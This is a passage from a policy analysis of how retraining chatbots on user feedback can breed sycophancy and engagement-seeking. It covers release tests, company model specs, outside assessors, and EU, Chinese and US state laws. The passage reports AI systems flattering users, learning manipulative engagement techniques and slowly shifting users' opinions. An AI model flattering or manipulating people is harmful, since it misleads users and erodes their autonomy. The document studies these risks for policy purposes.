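One exploratory answer may not be a fair test, though. People who have learned to work with tables may dislike their first answer in paragraphs but prefer paragraphs after a month. To find out, the developer would have to give some users paragraphs for weeks, which takes more resources and amounts to an experiment on them. It would also have to choose which alternatives to try, and would learn nothing about the rest.

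### Release tests and user settings

A test for sycophancy is more useful if a bad result stops a release. OpenAI had no such test when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. The developer should set the pass mark before seeing the results, when it is under less pressure to excuse a failure. The test may delay a release, and somebody has to decide what counts as flattery.

Developers can avoid part of that decision by telling the chatbot about the same quarrel twice, once from each person's side. If it tells each person that they were right and the other was wrong, at least one answer is mistaken, whoever was to blame. The same method can detect excessive criticism, where the chatbot blames whoever is asking. Developers should keep some of the quarrels out of training, because a model trained on all of them could learn to do well on them without becoming less sycophantic in general.

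There is some evidence that training can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic included data on relationship guidance in Claude Opus 4.7's training, and reports that the model was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked for such guidance. Sycophancy also fell in other areas. The two versions may have differed in other ways, so the new data may not explain the whole improvement. To study what people ask for, Anthropic also identified requests for personal guidance in a sample of about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026.

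Separate controls for memory and training let users protect themselves to some extent, but neither setting protects them from what a model has learned from everybody else. If the people most worried about manipulation refuse to let their data be used for training, the remaining data will also underrepresent them. Many people never change the default settings, so the developer in effect chooses for them, even if it presents the settings as a free choice.

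### What companies promise and what outsiders can check

Several companies have published descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI announced the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models, and Microsoft released its own rulebook in September, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

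*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a promise about OpenAI's own aims as well as its model's behaviour. It says the company intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The earlier *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user with little money who asks about a paid plan, and says the model should point out that the free plan may be enough. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they do us good, not out of compulsion. Both companies decide for themselves which use is beneficial.

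The two companies approach autonomy a little differently. Anthropic accepts users' reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but Claude should respond differently if they have said they want to improve. Claude therefore has to estimate what the person would think. OpenAI is more wary of such estimates. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it warns against optimising for "immediate approval" but also against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it.

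| | OpenAI's stated aim | Anthropic's stated aim | What outsiders can test | What they need company data for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Benefit to users, not revenue or unhelpful time | Engaging only as a trusted friend is | Whether answers try to prolong a chat | What training rewards and which A/B results decide a release |
| Sycophancy | Objective answers unless the user asks for a point of view | No flattery and no encouragement of unhealthy reliance | Answers to invented or donated conversations | How often it occurs among all users |
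| Autonomy | Help people reflect and leave the decision to them | Respect users' decisions about their own lives | Whether single answers do this | How months of use change people's choices |

OpenAI also lets its models use memories to understand a user's preferences, but says they shouldn't adopt a point of view merely because they think the user wants to hear it (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Outsiders can test whether models comply, and the Algorithms+Elections Project found that ChatGPT's memory moved answers slightly towards the user's own party. The new version of the Model Spec was only days old at the time, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow it.

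OpenAI has released test scenarios, called Model Spec Evals, that cover as many of the statements in its Model Spec as possible. It reports that its newer models comply more often, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules written after them. Tests like these depend on clear rules, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so don't show what a model should do in hard cases.

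Even perfect compliance in such tests would not show what the company trains for. A developer could write excellent rules for individual answers and still release whichever version people used most. OpenAI states that the Spec does not fully describe its training and that it covers the model, not other parts of the product such as memory. Meta's engineers have published more detail about how user signals enter training, but for a chatbot designed for engagement.

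Companies can give outside assessors more access. OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangements include secure work on OpenAI's premises and rules for publishing the findings. Assessors with similar access could check the promise about time-on-site by looking at the reward signals, the A/B results behind each release and the surveys of users who left. They could not tell how much the chatbot had changed its users, however, without a long-running control group.

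## What the law covers and what policymakers must decide

Companies can drop voluntary commitments at any time, so it matters which parts of the feedback loop the law covers. Rules can cover the data used for retraining, the product's design, its effects on people, or what outsiders may inspect. The European Union, China and several American states have passed such rules, but mostly for companion apps, for children, or for systems used to make decisions about people, so an adult who asks a general chatbot about politics gets much less protection.

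### Rules on the data

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act specifically addresses feedback loops. It requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. For example, an employer's system might rank job applicants and learn from who does well in interviews. If it wrongly ranks people with career breaks at the bottom, recruiters won't interview them, and the system will never receive the interview results that would show the error.

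High-risk systems are mainly those intended for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, education, credit and policing. The list includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but not a general chatbot that influences voters without being intended to. Most chatbots therefore fall outside Article 15(4). According to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, a developer may also conclude that a listed system is not high-risk, but the developer must document this assessment before release and register the system.

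Even recruitment systems don't have to comply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. The duties for systems on the list were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

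For now, the EU's main control on retraining is its data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A company needs a legal ground to use personal data, and chats usually contain some. Many developers rely on "legitimate interests", which doesn't require consent. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that this ground can cover AI training. The company must have a lawful purpose and need the data for it, and the interests of the people whose data it uses must not outweigh its own. Those people may object to the use.

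Privacy campaigners argue that companies should have to get people's consent before training AI on their data. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public posts, and that November the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that legitimate interests can cover AI training. The use of sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions, is also disputed. It normally requires explicit consent or another special ground, but people mention such things in ordinary requests, so developers can hardly filter them all out. It is unsettled what a company must do if someone objects after a model has been trained on their chats.

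These disputes are about whether a company may use the data, and barely address what the model learns from it. With a user's valid consent, the company can train on her thumbs-up ratings even if this makes the chatbot more flattering.

China regulates training data more strictly for human-like interactive AI services, under rules that took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), would normally have required separate consent for training on any user interaction data. The final text, translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires it only for interaction data that are sensitive personal information. Training on a conversation about depression would probably still need separate consent, but training on a thumbs-up for a bread recipe would not.

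When China's draft rules came out, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that their impact would depend on whether they covered only AI companions or nearly all chatbots. The final rules cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude question answering, work assistants, customer service, education and research, unless they involve such interaction. It is still unclear whether the rules cover a general chatbot that some people use for spreadsheets and others confide in every night. Latham & Watkins, in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), considers it unlikely that the rules extend to providers outside China.

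### Rules on the design

China also bars providers of these services from making it a goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. A clause added after the draft bans catering to users so excessively that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. This comes close to a ban on harmful sycophancy, but it seems to require both dependence and damaged relationships. A chatbot that only made people surer of their opinions would probably not break it.

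Some of the duties are easier to check. Providers must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, let them leave without trying to keep them talking, and not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors.

California's first companion-chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does, or from encouraging more use.

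The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that this restricted speech to all users, including adults, and that it was unclear whether addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025) quotes the objection. Legislators dropped the clause, and the law they passed does not limit training for engagement. It requires a notice where users could mistake the chatbot for a human, a protocol for conversations about suicide, and, for users known to be minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break.

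Oregon and Washington have since adopted limits on the techniques chatbots may use to keep minors engaged, which take effect on 1 January 2027. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) compares them with California's law. In Oregon, operators must take reasonable measures to prevent variable rewards or affirmations that reinforce behaviour or maximise engagement. Washington's longer list includes excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use, and outputs that promote isolation from family or friends. Both laws also cover chatbots that simulate loneliness when a minor wants to leave.

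These rules forbid particular techniques, so a developer could keep training a model for engagement and filter out the forbidden ones. The model might then learn other techniques, as happened when Williams and colleagues filtered out false booking confirmations.

California has also passed stricter rules for minors. In 2025 the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably put engagement before safety. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that he signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The law sets time limits for minors and requires operators to have safety plans and to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported it. A business coalition had opposed an earlier version unless legislators amended it, though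 its letter, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (California Chamber of Commerce, 2026), called the bill an important step in the right direction.

A time limit reduces a minor's exposure to a chatbot but doesn't change how the chatbot has learned to behave. AB 1709, signed the same day, regulates design more directly, but it applies to social media. Companies must remove "addictive" features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16, or keep those users off their platforms.

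The EU plans a Digital Fairness Act that would target manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation, and could cover adults too. The European Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The proposal would become law only after the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a final text, which often takes years.

### Rules on effects

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned harmful manipulation since February 2025, for chatbots as well as high-risk systems. A regulator has to show that

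1. the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
2. these materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
3. people therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken; and
4. this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban also covers systems that cause this distortion without the developer intending it. In its guidelines on the ban, the Commission recognises that a system can learn manipulative techniques when training on human feedback rewards them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a regulator has to prove all four conditions, and the last three are especially hard to prove when the influence is gradual.

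In the United States, people have sued over addictive design under ordinary liability law. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The same month, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law in a case about children's safety. These verdicts don't bind other courts, and neither case was about chatbots.

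Chatbot users could bring similar claims, perhaps more easily in one respect, because the company can't attribute the chatbot's answers to other users. They would still have to prove that the design harmed them personally. Medical records might help them prove this in cases of addiction or self-harm, but there is no comparable record of a change in political opinions.

### What outsiders can inspect

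In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they use what people tell the chatbots, and how they test for harm, especially to children. Their answers could reveal what they train their chatbots to do. The study does not accuse the companies of breaking the law, but the agency can use what it learns to bring cases later.

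An earlier version of California's SB 243 required regular third-party audits with published summaries, but amendments replaced them with self-reporting, a weaker form of scrutiny. From July 2027, operators must report their protocols for suicidal users and how often they referred someone to a crisis service. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because it can rise when more users are in danger, when the product becomes more popular, or when the operator gets better at noticing users at risk.

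In China, providers of human-like AI services must send the authorities a safety assessment before launch, after major technical changes, and when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how providers process training data and how long people use the service, but it doesn't have to measure whether users' attitudes or relationships have changed. The draft rules would have required providers to assess how dependent their users were. The final rules don't include this general duty, but they require providers to warn users who show signs of excessive dependence.

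The final text also added fines, but they are small. The highest, 200,000 yuan or about $30,000, applies only when a violation harms someone's life or health. For a provider with a million users, this is about three US cents per user. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which would be a much greater threat.

The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a 2025 code of practice, which names harmful manipulation as one of four such risks. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms and search engines, but this helps them study a chatbot only if it legally counts as one of these.

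### A chatbot that shifts opinions a little each month

Suppose a general chatbot has 10 million adult users and its developer retrains it every month on their thumbs-up ratings. Users tend to approve of answers sympathetic to drivers, so each version's answers are a little more sympathetic. Without anyone at the company intending it, users' views move against a congestion charge by 0.01 standard deviations a month, and the shifts add up without fading. If opinion follows a bell curve and half of the users supported the charge at first, about 45% support it after a year, which means about 480,000 people have changed sides.

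| Rule | Does it apply in December 2026? | What it requires of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, if the ratings or chats are personal data | A legal ground, information for users and a right to object |
| AI Act, notice to users | Yes | Make sure users know they are dealing with an AI |
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | No, because the chatbot is not high-risk | Nothing |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Probably not | Nothing, unless a regulator can prove all four conditions |
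| AI Act, systemic risks | Only to the most powerful models | Assess and reduce risks, possibly including this one |
| China's rules | Only if it offers continuing emotional interaction | Separate consent for sensitive chats, reminders and a safety assessment |
| California's SB 243 | Possibly, if it can sustain a relationship | Notices and a protocol for suicidal users |
| Oregon's and Washington's laws | No, they start in January 2027 | Nothing yet; the limits on engagement techniques will protect only minors |

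The legal duties that clearly apply would do little about the shift. Objecting under the GDPR, like opting out, doesn't protect a user from what the model has learned from other users. A notice that the chatbot is an AI may not help much either, since such a label did not weaken the effect of flattery in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

Article 5 would be difficult to apply. If the chatbot had learned to hide traffic figures that favour the congestion charge, a regulator might call this deceptive, but a slight change in emphasis would be harder to classify. The regulator would also have to identify a decision that users would not otherwise have taken, such as a vote, and show significant harm, and people disagree about whether losing the charge is a harm.

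Even if Article 15(4) covered the chatbot, a developer could argue that a model it retrains offline and releases each month doesn't "continue to learn" in the Act's sense. The Act also does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so its duties cover only the versions a developer releases.

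Nothing in the table requires developers to find out whether users' opinions have changed, except perhaps the duties on the most powerful models. A developer that did find a change would have no clear duty to stop causing it.

### Consent by default or by choice

Policymakers could require companies to ask users before training on their chats. The best argument against this is that it could make the training data even less representative than opt-outs already do. The argument that developers would have too little data is weaker. Suppose people send a chatbot 100 million messages a day and rate one in a thousand, about the rate at which Meta's users sent hearts. If only 5% of users agreed to training, and they were as active as the rest, the developer would still get 5,000 ratings a day, which in 20 days would match the roughly 100,000 hearts that Meta used to train its reward model.

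The best argument for asking users for consent first is that leaving a setting unchanged does not show agreement. This matters most for intimate conversations, where people may reveal things they would tell nobody else. China's final rule, which requires separate consent for sensitive data, is therefore easier to defend than a rule requiring consent for every thumbs-up. Neither rule can replace limits on what developers train their systems for, because users who agree to share their data have not thereby agreed to be influenced.

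### Engagement as a training target

A limit on training for engagement would address the cause rather than particular techniques. Users can't tell from a conversation what a company rewarded in training, and companies may feel forced to copy a competitor that gains users by training for engagement. A rule that applied to all of them would reduce this pressure.

Opponents can reply that a ban would penalise companies for improvements that make people want to return. In the United States, they can also raise the free-speech objection that the Electronic Frontier Foundation made to California's original clause. A ban would also be hard to define. For example, a ban on rewarding clicks or time spent would not have covered the training of Meta's AI characters, which relied mainly on annotators' judgements.

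A rule would also have to cover release decisions, since a company could otherwise release the most-used version without rewarding engagement in training. For adults, it may be more practical to let companies measure engagement but forbid them to base a release on it unless they also measure whether users are better off. The case for a ban is stronger for children, who are less able to notice that a product is holding their attention and to stop using it.

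### A duty to test for long-term effects

Lawmakers could require large developers to keep long-running control groups. Longer tests can need far fewer people. In the congestion-charge example, a test would need about 1,100 people in each group to reliably detect the shift of 0.12 standard deviations that builds up over a year, compared with about 157,000 to detect a single month's shift. Even a service with 100,000 monthly users, one of China's thresholds for a safety assessment, could run the year-long test with about 2% of them, plus some extra to allow for dropouts.

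The main objection to such surveys is that they collect sensitive answers, though an independent body could hold the data. Someone would also have to choose the questions, and reassuring results about loneliness would not show whether users' opinions on immigration had changed. This limitation is a reason to ask about more subjects rather than to avoid testing.

It is harder to decide what should follow if the test finds a shift, because the shift may be for the better. A duty to investigate and publish the result would be safer than an automatic ban on the new version.

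### Access for researchers

Outside researchers need access to users' conversations with chatbots because a company has little reason to look for effects that would embarrass it, and can choose which findings to publish. The best argument against access is privacy. People have told chatbots things they never agreed to share with a university, and removing names may not protect someone who has described her job, illness and divorce.

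Researchers can use reward signals and A/B test results to check whether a company trains for engagement, without reading users' conversations. Lawmakers could therefore require access to these training records sooner, and with fewer safeguards, than access to conversations. Companies would object that the records are trade secrets, but a regulator can inspect them in confidence. To measure changes in users, researchers could submit an analysis for the company to run on its own data and receive only the totals, though someone would have to check that the company ran it correctly.

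### Who may decide which values a loop favours

If developers choose their AI systems' values, customers who dislike those values can at least switch to a competitor, but only if they know what the values are. Several companies may also offer more variety than one official standard would.

Elected governments answer to voters, so they have a better claim to make choices that affect everyone. But a government can use control over training to protect itself from criticism. China's rules require training data for human-like AI services to conform to socialist core values, and forbid content that violates those values. Feedback between users and a system trained on such data could gradually move users towards the government's views, and their later approval would be poor evidence that they agreed freely.

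Users could choose the values their own chatbot follows. This respects their differences, but it risks political fragmentation and gives no say to other people who bear the consequences.

None of the three should decide alone. Legislators can ban deception, protect children and require developers to publish what their training rewards, all without taking a side on the congestion charge. Developers would still have to choose a default, because a chatbot has to answer people who have never changed the settings. A panel of randomly chosen citizens could review that default before each major release. The panel should include people who don't use the chatbot, since it is less likely to have shaped their views.
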